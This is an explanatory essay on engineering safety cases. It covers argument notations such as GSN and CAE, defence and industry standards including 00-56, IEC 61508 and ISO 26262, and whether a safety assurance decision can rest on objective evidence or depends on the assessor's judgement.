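# Can safety assurance rest on objective evidence? Safety case standards and the limits of assessors' evidence

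## What a safety case is and how claims, arguments and evidence fit together

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms, aircraft, medical devices and military equipment. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security or availability.

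The definition says "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The case has to show that the remaining risk is within an agreed tolerable level. The definition includes the use and the environment because almost anything can be dangerous in the wrong setting. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) makes this point with the example of an ordinary house brick. The system itself may be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

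The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe the operators as its owners, who must produce it and keep it accurate while the system is in service. An assessor, a person or body independent of the developer, judges whether the case is adequate. The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, lists certification bodies, auditors and regulators in this role. The case mainly informs the decision whether to put the system into use. It also informs earlier decisions, such as whether the basic design concept is acceptable, and later ones, such as whether to modify the system, collect more evidence or retire it.

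On large projects the assessor decides more than once. Kelly reports that the builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station presented safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before exporting power to the national grid. Leaving the case until the design is finished can be expensive. At the Sellafield Alpha Reduction Plant, another British nuclear facility, the designers twice produced a firm proposal before anyone considered the safety case, and both times the safety work exposed problems that forced a redesign. Only the third redesign, which considered the safety case from the start, produced a plant that anyone could argue was safe.

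### Why regulators asked for arguments

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Kelly, the companies involved in Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster knew about safety and had safety standards, but had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly.

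Until then regulators had relied mainly on prescriptive standards, which list the methods a developer must use or the construction rules a design must follow. Operators claimed their systems were safe because they complied with these standards. Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994, which put the burden of demonstrating safety back on the operator. Under a goal-based standard, the regulator sets the safety outcome and the developer must argue that the system achieves it.

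The change also had practical reasons besides the accidents. Kelly (2011) observes in *Introduction to Safety Cases* that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Prescriptive rules also usually come without the reasoning behind them. A rule that requires a certain wall thickness, for example, is the conclusion of somebody else's safety argument, and without that argument nobody can tell whether it still holds for a new design. Rushby (2015) adds in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that such rules are backward-looking, since regulators derive them from past accidents and systems.

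Prescriptive standards can still work very well. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft set out 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and in 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements for it. He argues for making the safety argument explicit because that record stops being a reliable guide when the technology changes.

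A goal-based regime also carries a risk, because the party making the argument wants a particular answer. An RAF Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins discusses these findings alongside the work of Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, who argues that the format encourages confirmation bias because the people writing a case presume the system is safe and look for support. Much therefore depends on the assessor and on what the assessor can learn from the evidence.

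### From the top claim down to the evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, a true-or-false statement about the system that the case sets out to support. Hawkins gives the example of an infusion pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin to patients. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. This claim is too vague to test by itself, so the case adds context through three references. The first identifies the exact pump by its design document, and the second defines routine use by the user's guide and the treatment guidelines. The third defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a common British criterion.

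The author then states a strategy, a short description of how they intend to support the claim. For the pump, the strategy is to address each credible hazard in turn. The term "credible hazards" also needs context, so the author points to the hazard log, the project's running list of identified dangers. The strategy yields three sub-claims that the design adequately addresses a risk, one each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each is still too broad for a single document to support, so the author keeps splitting claims and adding context until the remaining claims are narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support directly. Hawkins stresses that writing down a claim does not mean assuming it. At each level the author has only proposed a way to support the claim, and should look for challenges before going further.

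Evidence is the bottom layer of a safety case. Kelly defines it broadly, as the results of observing, analysing, testing, simulating and estimating the properties of a system. Estimates matter because operators usually present a safety case before the system first runs. Kelly and McDermid point out that much of the case therefore rests on predictions of how the system and its operators will behave.

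Engineers also separate evidence by its subject. Product evidence concerns the system itself, such as test results. Process evidence concerns how people developed the system, such as records of reviews or audits of the tools they used. Kelly's lecture slides include a small safety case for a control system, and the case uses both kinds. Its product evidence includes formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has a stated property), which supports the claim that one hazard cannot occur. It also includes fault tree analysis, which supports the claims that a second hazard has a probability below one in a million per year and a third below one in a thousand. Development records are the process evidence, and they support the claim that the software meets the appropriate safety integrity level, a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be and which methods are expected for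 it.

Process evidence is generally weaker than product evidence. A disciplined team can still write faulty software, and a record of its discipline will not reveal the fault. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between a well-run process and software that has the required integrity, and propose to narrow it with an explicit argument about the product. Process evidence does help the assessor judge how far to trust the product evidence, for example by showing whether competent people ran the tests. Hawkins recommends keeping such material in a separate confidence argument, linked to the main argument about risk at the points where a doubt needs answering. Mixing the two arguments tends to produce a long, rambling case in which the reader loses sight of how the design controls the hazards.

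A safety case has to explain how its evidence supports its safety objectives. In reviewing safety cases, Kelly often found hundreds of pages of failure tables with almost no explanation of how they related to the objectives, so readers had to guess the argument. He concludes that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having an actual safety case.

### Toulmin's layout and the two notations

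A single step of such an argument is usually modelled on a six-part layout that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. For example, the claim might be that an infusion pump stops when its reservoir runs dry. The data are the facts offered in support, such as a report of bench tests. The warrant is the reason for thinking that the data bear on the claim, in this case that a pump that stops on the bench will stop in use. The backing supports the warrant, and could be a study showing that the bench reproduces conditions on a hospital ward. The qualifier states how strongly the claim follows ("almost certainly"), and the rebuttal names circumstances in which the claim would fail, such as a temperature outside the tested range.

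The layout is useful for safety work because it separates the facts from the warrant, the reason those facts justify a conclusion. Two engineers can agree on everything in the bench report and still disagree about the warrant.

Specialists disagree about how good a foundation Toulmin's work is for safety cases. Hawkins holds that existing notations built on it contain everything a compelling safety case needs, while Rushby calls Toulmin's influence unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept the conclusion, whatever the subject. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter because he was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. The disagreement affects how much of a safety case an outsider can check. If the steps follow by logic alone, an assessor can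 concentrate on the premises, but if each step depends on a warrant specific to the field, the assessor also needs expertise in that field to judge the steps.

Researchers at the University of York first tried to apply Toulmin's layout directly to industrial safety cases. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of the work submitted to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, industrial users found they needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. In the early 1990s the researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking software requirements into hierarchies, creating Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

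GSN represents a safety argument as a diagram. Claims, which the notation calls goals, appear in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, and references to evidence, called solutions, in circles. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A solid-headed arrow links a claim to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow links it to its context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) forbids loops, so that no claim can end up supporting itself. It also requires every goal to be a full statement and every solution to be a noun phrase, because a solution "makes no claim" and only points to an item of evidence. For example, the solution "Fault tree for hazard H1" might be cited in support of the goal "Hazard H1 is sufficiently unlikely", but somebody has to decide whether the fault tree supports that goal.

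The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, which the British firm Adelard developed. Its diagrams contain much the same information with different shapes and with the arrows reversed. Rushby sees the larger difference in emphasis: GSN concentrates on the structure of the whole argument, while CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step. CAE's methodology offers authors five building blocks for those steps:

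- Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts, for instance one for each component or each operating mode.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as another unit of the same design.
- Concretion replaces a vague term with a precise one, as when "adequately safe" becomes a stated limit on risk.
- Calculation derives the claim from other values by computation or proof.
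- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to an item of evidence that supports it directly.

Each block is valid only under certain conditions. For example, a decomposition over an aircraft's operating modes (on the ground, in the air and in transition between them) works only if there are no other modes, and the case must also justify that assumption. The evidence incorporation block connects claims to evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a claim as a proposition that may be true or false, and evidence as a description of, or pointer to, some observation or experiment. It links the two through a documented human assessment that the evidence is persuasive.

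### Kelly's factory press

Kelly has taught GSN using the example of a controller for a factory press, a machine that closes when an operator works the controls and could close on a hand. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, reproduces the diagram. Its argument, in outline, is as follows.

- Top claim: the logic of the control system is fault free.
  - Strategy: show that the control system satisfies all its safety requirements.
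    - If the controls jam in the "on" position, the press halts.
    - If the operator releases the controls before the press reaches its point of no return, the press aborts the operation.
    - If any single component fails, the control system halts the press and sounds a klaxon.
    - Evidence: black-box test results and the controller's state machine.
  - Strategy: show that the software is free of all identified hazards. Context: the list of identified software hazards.
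    - The press can open unintentionally, after the point of no return, only because a component has failed.
    - The press can close unintentionally only because a component has failed.
    - Evidence: fault tree results for the event "hand trapped in press due to command error", and the results of hazard-directed tests.

The point of no return is the position beyond which the press can no longer stop. Black-box tests feed inputs to the controller and check its outputs without looking inside. The state machine describes the controller as a set of states with rules for moving between them. It supports two narrower claims below the requirements, one of which is that the rule for aborting an operation includes the case where the button signal goes from true to false.

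To build the fault tree, an analyst starts from the unwanted event, the trapped hand, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would be sufficient to cause it, which are called cut sets. If the tree is complete and every cut set contains at least one component failure, the logic cannot trap a hand while all the components are working, as the claim about unintended closing requires. The hazard-directed tests check the same claim on the press itself. Testers try to provoke the dangerous movement and record what the press does.

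The diagram shows an assessor the purpose of the tree, the test results and the state machine, which might otherwise arrive as three appendices. It also shows where the argument is weak. The hazard strategy covers only "identified" hazards, meaning those that somebody thought of. The klaxon requirement covers single failures but not two at once. The diagram attaches a list of hazards to one strategy but no list of requirements to the other, so a reader cannot tell whether the three requirements shown are all there are. "Fault free" is also a stronger claim than anything beneath it, because the logic could satisfy every listed requirement, avoid every listed hazard and still contain a fault that nobody had considered.

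The published example contains a small discrepancy of this kind. The words "after the point of no return" qualify the claim about opening in the diagram, but the claim about closing in the accompanying text. This changes what is being claimed about a press that might crush a hand. The notation cannot detect the mismatch, so a reader has to notice it.

The diagram also leaves out a good deal of the reasoning behind the arrow from the claim about unintended closing to the hazard-directed tests. Bloomfield and Rushby spell out a similar step in a different case. To rely on a set of tests, an assessor must believe that the method for telling a pass from a failure is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software in the product. The assessor must also believe that nothing else could undermine the tests, a separate claim that needs its own support. The fault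 tree raises similar questions, such as whether the analyst left out a branch.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard for GSN states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument, and it leaves readers to determine whether the evidence adequately supports the top claim. Weaver and his co-authors explain why. Ideally, a safety argument would be valid, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion, and its premises would all be true. For most systems, the available evidence does not allow such a proof. GSN therefore accepts inductive arguments, in which the premises make the conclusion only probable, and somebody has to judge whether it is probable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to make each step deductive wherever they can, adding any claims needed to do so. This would make more of the judgement explicit, though the assessor would still have to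 decide whether to believe the added claims.

### Three senses of "objective"

Defence Standard 00-55, a British military standard for safety-critical software, required a safety case to give a justification "based on objective evidence". The phrase suggests that the justification should not depend on judgement. Whether that is possible depends on what "objective" means, and the word has at least three senses that are easily confused.

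Evidence may be objective in the sense that it is checkable, meaning there is a record that anyone with access can inspect. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance on assurance cases uses roughly this sense when it calls for evidence that is verifiable and auditable, under version control, and compiled or approved by competent people. Evidence may also be objective because it is independent of its producer, so that a different team following the same procedure would get the same result. Or it may be objective in the sense that it settles whether the claim is true.

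Consider the press again, and suppose that the testers ran 500 hazard-directed tests. For each one they logged the software version, the timing of the button signal, the position of the press and the outcome, and in no case did the press close when it should not have. The log is checkable, since an assessor can open it and compare the version number with that of the controller on the factory floor. The results are also independent of the people who produced them, at least in the sense that another team running the same 500 tests on the same controller should see the same outcomes. (The choice of tests is another matter. A different team might well have picked a different 500.)

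The log does not settle whether the press can close unintentionally only through a component failure, because that claim covers every sequence of inputs the controller will ever receive. For example, a fault could appear only when an operator releases the button and presses it again within a few milliseconds. If no test included that sequence, the log would be the same with or without the fault. Making the record tidier or having a second laboratory repeat the tests would not help.

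A single failed test would have been much more informative. If the press had closed by itself even once with every component working, the claim would have been false, however many other tests had succeeded. Test evidence can therefore come close to proving that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

Evidence can sometimes be decisive. Anyone who can read the controller's state machine can settle whether the rule for aborting includes the button signal going false, but that is a claim about a design description. To conclude anything about how the real press behaves, the assessor also has to accept that the controller implements the description, that the button's wiring delivers the signal, and that the requirement was right. Each step up the diagram depends on something that the document at the bottom does not contain.

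Evidence can also stop supporting a claim even though the record hasn't changed. Kelly and McDermid describe a fault tree that supports a claim about the probability of a hazard until experience in service contradicts the failure rates used in it, or the assumption that the failures were independent. Their second example is a buzzer on British trains that sounds when a train passes a signal at danger. A safety case may depend on the assumption, perhaps unstated, that drivers respond to the warning. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. Test records showing that the buzzer works would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the conclusion that the warning keeps trains safe.

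An assessor who demands objective evidence can expect good records, repeatable results and decisive answers to some narrow questions. But the decision is about the top claim, that the whole system is acceptably safe in use, and no item of evidence for the press settles even the more modest claim that its logic is free of faults. Can the assurance of safety rest on objective evidence, or does it ultimately rest on the judgement of the people who connect that evidence to the claim?

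## What the standards ask for, in wording and in practice

Defence Standard 00-55, the source of the phrase "based on objective evidence", is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). It replaced a 1991 interim version and was the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case. The developer had to use objective evidence to justify a fairly narrow claim, that the software satisfied the safety aspects of its written technical requirements. A developer could justify that claim completely and still deliver a dangerous system if the requirements were incomplete.

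In 2004 the Ministry replaced 00-55 with a new issue of its general safety standard, 00-56, which required a broader claim. The safety case had to contain a structured argument that the evidence was "sufficient to show that the system is safe", as quoted in a 2013 presentation by AWE and Dstl, two British defence research organisations. According to *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the 2007 version, whether the evidence is sufficient is one of the subtlest questions in constructing a safety argument.

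The October 2023 version of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Objective evidence now has its own short clause: "Where practicable, the contractor shall provide objective evidence." The standard's list of definitions does not include the term. The words "where practicable" are a large concession because they allow a contractor to rest part of a safety case on evidence that is not objective.

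Other industries have their own standards. EN 50129 covers railway signalling, ISO 26262 road vehicles, and UL 4600 autonomous products such as driverless cars. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 covers assurance for systems and software in general.

| Standard | Edition | What the developer must provide |
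|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-55 | 1997, since superseded | A justification "based on objective evidence" that the software satisfies its safety requirements |
| Defence Standard 00-56 (now written 00-056) | Issue 8, October 2023 | A "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application and environment |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 | 2019 | Assurance, meaning "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved |
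| EN 50129 | 2018 | A documented demonstration that the product complies with its specified safety requirements |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | An argument that the vehicle system achieves functional safety, with evidence compiled from the products of development work |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use |
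| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010; voting on a third closed in November 2026 | Documents from each stage of the safety lifecycle, and an assessment of them; no explicit requirement for a safety case |

00-55 and EN 50129 require a claim of conformity, that the product meets the safety requirements written for it. 00-56 and UL 4600 require a claim about safety itself. ISO 26262 falls somewhere between, because it defines "functional safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in the vehicle's electronics. If a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a pale lorry for the sky, nothing has malfunctioned, so the standard doesn't cover the danger. 15026 defines assurance in terms of confidence, which belongs to a person, so its definition concerns what would entitle someone to believe a claim.

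### The auditor's phrase

"Objective evidence" was a quality-auditing term long before anyone applied it to safety cases. An American military specification of 1963, MIL-Q-9858A, required contractors to make "objective evidence of quality conformance" available to the government's representative. The phrase in 00-55, which was also written for defence contractors, probably comes from this tradition.

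The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Such evidence can come from observation, measurement, tests or other means. According to a note, objective evidence for an audit generally consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is verifiable and relevant to the audit criteria. ISO 9000 defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product or process has fulfilled specified requirements.

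Suppose a company's own procedure requires it to calibrate every torque wrench once a year. An auditor picks six wrenches from the workshop, reads the serial numbers and asks for the certificates. Five are less than a year old and one is fourteen months old, so the company has clearly broken its procedure for that wrench. The auditor does not need to know whether a year is the right interval, or whether anything bad happens when a wrench drifts out of calibration, because whoever wrote the procedure already settled those questions.

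Conformity assessment, the field that covers certification, inspection and laboratory testing, follows the same pattern. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration's 1996 quality regulation for medical devices also adopted the auditors' formula, defining verification as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that a device fulfils specified requirements. The version in force since February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485, the ISO quality standard for device makers, and the definitions in ISO 9000.

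Device makers must also validate a device by confirming, through objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for its intended use. For an infusion pump, verification might show that the pump delivers within 5% of the dose the nurse has set, while validation might show that nurses on a busy ward set the right dose. Validation comes closer to showing that the device is safe, but it still compares the device with needs that somebody has listed.

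On safety, the European Medical Device Regulation of 2017 switches terms and calls for "clinical evidence", defined as clinical data and evaluation results of sufficient amount and quality to allow "a qualified assessment of whether the device is safe" and brings the intended benefit. This definition involves a qualified assessor, whereas the ISO 9000 definition of objective evidence does not, and for the torque wrenches it hardly needs to.

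A safety claim differs from a claim about torque wrenches in two ways. First, an audit starts from a written requirement, whereas a safety case must also show that the requirements are the right ones and that none is missing. The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record evidence that the set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. An auditor can check that analysts held the hazard workshops, used a recognised method and wrote down what they found, but no record can show that they thought of everything. Second, a safety claim also concerns the future. The wrench claim is about a calibration last March, while the claim about the press in the previous section is that it will not injure its operators' hands for as long as the factory runs it.

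Objective evidence in the auditor's sense is therefore the checkable kind described in the previous section. To conclude from it that the system is safe, somebody has to supply the requirement and defend it.

The 2023 defence standard defines a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", yet it requires the safety case to be compelling. Any reader can verify that a safety case exists and contains an argument that cites evidence, but whether it is compelling depends on who is reading it and how much they know.

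### What the developer hands over

Under 00-56, the contractor keeps an "information set", which holds everything about the design and its analysis that is relevant to safety. It has to be good enough for other people to review and repeat the safety-relevant work. The safety case draws its evidence from this set. The contract might not require the contractor to deliver either the information set or the safety case. If the Ministry wants to pass support of the equipment to another company later, it has to write delivery of the safety case into the contract.

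The Ministry normally receives reports instead. The standard lists eight kinds of document: the safety management plan, an audit plan and audit reports, hazard log reports, progress reports, the safety case report, a safety summary for whoever integrates the product into a larger system, and a "command summary" for the officer who has to manage the risk in service. The safety case report must contain the key elements of the argument, and a reader should in principle be able to trace everything else from it, including any counter-evidence. (Counter-evidence is evidence that could refute a safety claim, such as an accident or a failed test.)

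In its companion volume of guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence asks that the report cover the hazards, the justification, the assumptions, the intended context of use and anything unusual about the design that might invite misuse. If safety depends on limiting how people use the equipment, the report should explain what happens if they ignore the limit, because a commander may have military reasons to do so. The report should also include evidence that somebody has challenged the justification and searched for counter-evidence.

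This last provision addresses part of the complaint that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. The main standard supports it by requiring that the contractor's engineering work be capable of detecting counter-evidence, so a test campaign that could not have failed would not qualify. The contractor must also supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. Tests are ordinarily preferable, but according to a note, some requirements can be demonstrated only by analysis, such as a study of failure modes combined with a manufacturer's failure rates.

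The requirements openly rely on judgement at several points. Contractors may use qualitative estimates where they cannot practicably quantify a likelihood, and they must use engineering judgement to choose a remedy when the shortfall is a departure from an agreed process. They also have to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each risk estimate so that others can reconstruct it. An auditor can then establish that an engineer judged a failure to be "remote", when and on what grounds. The record is objective evidence that the engineer made the judgement, but not that the judgement was right.

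The railway standard EN 50129 fixes the layout of the safety case more tightly, in six parts: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases and a conclusion. The quality and safety management reports are largely process evidence. The technical safety report has to explain why the design is safe, including how it behaves when components fail. Under ISO 26262, the layout is freer, and a carmaker should build up the safety case during development from documents that its engineers produce anyway. UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that the developer's argument should either address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no minimum level of performance on the road.

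### What the assessor has to conclude

The 2023 defence standard divides the assessor's work among several people. The contractor appoints a safety auditor, independent of the teams under audit, who checks that the contractor has carried out its safety management plan. The Ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor from another organisation, with reasonable access to the information set. This auditor checks whether the plan was suitable and whether the results are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". Only an "accountable person" on the Ministry's side can judge that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

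The contractor's auditor checks whether people did what the plan required, and objective evidence, in the ISO 9000 sense, can be nearly enough to establish that. It helps the independent auditor less, because the accountable person has to weigh the remaining risk against the trouble, time and money it would take to reduce it further, and the records are not enough to decide that.

Other standards call for a similar verdict. Under ISO 26262, an assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection of the vehicle system's functional safety. IEC 61508 calls for a functional safety assessment, which the Ministry's guidance describes as judging whether the functional safety achieved is adequate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be at least an independent person for the least demanding safety functions and an independent organisation for the most demanding. IEC's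 *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, extends minimum levels of independence to verification, validation and audit.

According to *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper on how to select evidence, the assessor needs to see that the evidence is comprehensive and compelling, while the developer also wants to produce it cheaply and avoid duplicating it. A project manager might consider a second independent analysis of the same hazard redundant, even if it would reassure an assessor. The standards require diverse evidence but don't specify how much is enough, so the developer and assessor have to agree on that themselves.

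### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 links evidence to acceptance differently, through safety integrity levels. Engineers first work out how dangerous the equipment would be without protection, and then how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. For example, suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor rises to a dangerous level about once in ten years, and that the company can tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The emergency shut-off can then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, which falls within level 3.

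| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can use component failure rates to estimate how likely the valve and its wiring are to fail, but they cannot do this for the software, because software does not wear out. A software fault is a mistake made during development, and it causes a failure whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. IEC 61508 calls such failures systematic, and deals with them by recommending development and testing methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level rises.

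The software part of the standard consists largely of tables that grade each method for each level. The 2010 edition grades the thoroughness of testing as follows, where R means recommended and HR means highly recommended.

| What the tests must exercise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement in the program | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Every branch (both outcomes of each decision) | R | R | HR | HR |
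| Every condition, shown to affect the decision on its own | R | R | R | HR |

A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to document the reasons and agree them with the assessor. The tables therefore allow exceptions, although in practice using the method may be easier than justifying its omission.

The tables also give the assessor much objective evidence. A coverage report shows whether the tests exercised every branch, and two laboratories with the same program and tests should produce the same report. But the tables do not state how much any method reduces the failure rate. An assessor cannot calculate from coverage of every condition that there will be fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The committee that wrote the tables judged that the methods suited the level, and an assessor who relies on the tables accepts that judgement.

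According to the summary of changes from IEC (2026), the third edition will distinguish more clearly between the integrity level that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves. Systematic capability is a grade for how well the component's developers have guarded against systematic faults. The new edition also has more detailed requirements on people's competence. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, with the 2010 edition still listed as the published one.

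### Does IEC 61508 require a safety case?

Sources disagree about whether IEC 61508 requires a safety case. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence states that the standard has "no explicit requirement for a safety case". A contractor who has followed it must build a safety case from the documents and assessment it produces. The contents list of the 2025 draft has clauses on functional safety assessment and audit but none on safety cases, which suggests that the new edition will not add an explicit requirement.

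Other engineers treat IEC 61508 as a source of safety case requirements. In *Characterizing the Chain of Evidence for Software Safety Cases*, Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and colleagues describe a safety case much as 00-55 had, as a set of arguments "based on objective evidence" that the software is acceptably safe. They observe that regulators increasingly demand safety cases, and use IEC 61508 to model the evidence a safety case should contain.

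The two positions on whether IEC 61508 requires a safety case are compatible, because one treats a safety case as a file of documents and the other treats it as an argument. The standard requires hazard analyses, specifications, test results, validation reports and an independent assessment, which together make up most of the evidence a safety case would cite. It does not require the developer to explain in writing why these documents show that the system is safe. Some standards derived from IEC 61508, including ISO 26262, add to the confusion by requiring a safety case by name.

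The main American military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, has the same gap. According to the Ministry's guidance, the standard is process-based and can be expected to produce much of the necessary evidence, but not the safety case itself. A contractor who has followed it and wants to sell to Britain has to add a structured argument to the safety assessment report.

### What counts as evidence in practice

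In practice, the evidence that developers supply under the standards varies greatly. In *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues explain that developers usually seek certification by complying with a safety standard and supplying evidence that they have met its criteria. They classify this evidence through a systematic review of the research literature, dividing it into information about the process and information about the product.

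- Process information includes plans for development and for verification, records of the activities that people carried out, and the competence of the staff.
- Product information includes hazard and risk analyses, specifications of requirements and design, the source code, the results of tests, simulations, reviews and formal proofs, and data from earlier service.

All of these can be objective evidence in the auditor's sense, since each leaves a record that somebody can inspect, but they differ a good deal in how much judgement went into them. A test log mostly records what a machine did, while a hazard analysis records what a group of engineers thought might go wrong, and another group might have produced a different list. The classification helps an assessor notice when a kind of evidence is missing, for instance when a safety case has forty test reports and no hazard analysis. It does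 not rank the items by strength, which would be hard to do without knowing which claim each one has to support.

### The new rules for automated driving

The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has chosen the safety case for self-driving cars. It adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

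Both rely on a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes the Global Technical Regulation as requiring the manufacturer to document "a comprehensive safety case" that shows the system can safely perform the entire task of driving. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on its safety after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance figure to separate safe from unsafe.

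The regulators made this choice deliberately. According to the session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained when he presented the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Traditional vehicle rules resemble the audit of the torque wrenches. For example, a rule might set a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, and a car would pass or fail when an inspector measured the distance. No list of such tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet on the road.

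Regulation No. 185 sets the conditions under which authorities approve vehicles with automated driving systems. A draft guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers the requirements for the safety case and the procedures for assessing compliance. It offers explanations and examples but creates no new obligations. Authorities that used to compare measurements such as stopping distance with a limit will have to decide whether a manufacturer's argument is good enough.

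## The demand for scientific evidence about the product itself

Some engineers think regulators should reject a safety claim until the developer has shown it to be true with evidence about the product itself. Their main text is the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which a committee of specialists wrote for the US National Academies. The committee treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The developer has to convince the regulator, and software of unknown dependability does not count as dependable. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, was a member of the committee. His mailing list post *Safety Cases* (2014) summarizes its demand that developers state every dependability claim unambiguously and show it to be true through scientifically valid evidence that experts can review.

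The committee asks for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. An explicit claim names a property, how often it may fail, and the conditions under which it holds. For example, a railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, because the mistake only delays a train. A signal that wrongly shows "go" could kill people, so the railway might tolerate that only once in 100 million hours. The developer must then present a "dependability case", which is much the same as an assurance case. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build.

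### Why a good process is not enough

Factories can judge a product by its process because they make many copies of the same thing. If inspectors sample a hundred bolts and find them sound, they learn something about the process and therefore about the bolts they did not sample. Software developers rarely make the same program twice, so a team's last program provides little evidence about its next one. The National Research Council concludes that the correlation between process and product is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. It also finds "no scientific basis" for claims that following the methods recommended for the highest safety integrity levels gives confidence in fewer than one failure per billion hours.

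*Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) cites a study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of aircraft software written to levels A and B, the two strictest levels of the DO-178B guidelines. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it. The worst code, written in C, had a defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while the best, written in SPARK, a restricted language, had one in every 250. They judged that about 1% of the defects had safety implications and found no significant difference between levels A and B.

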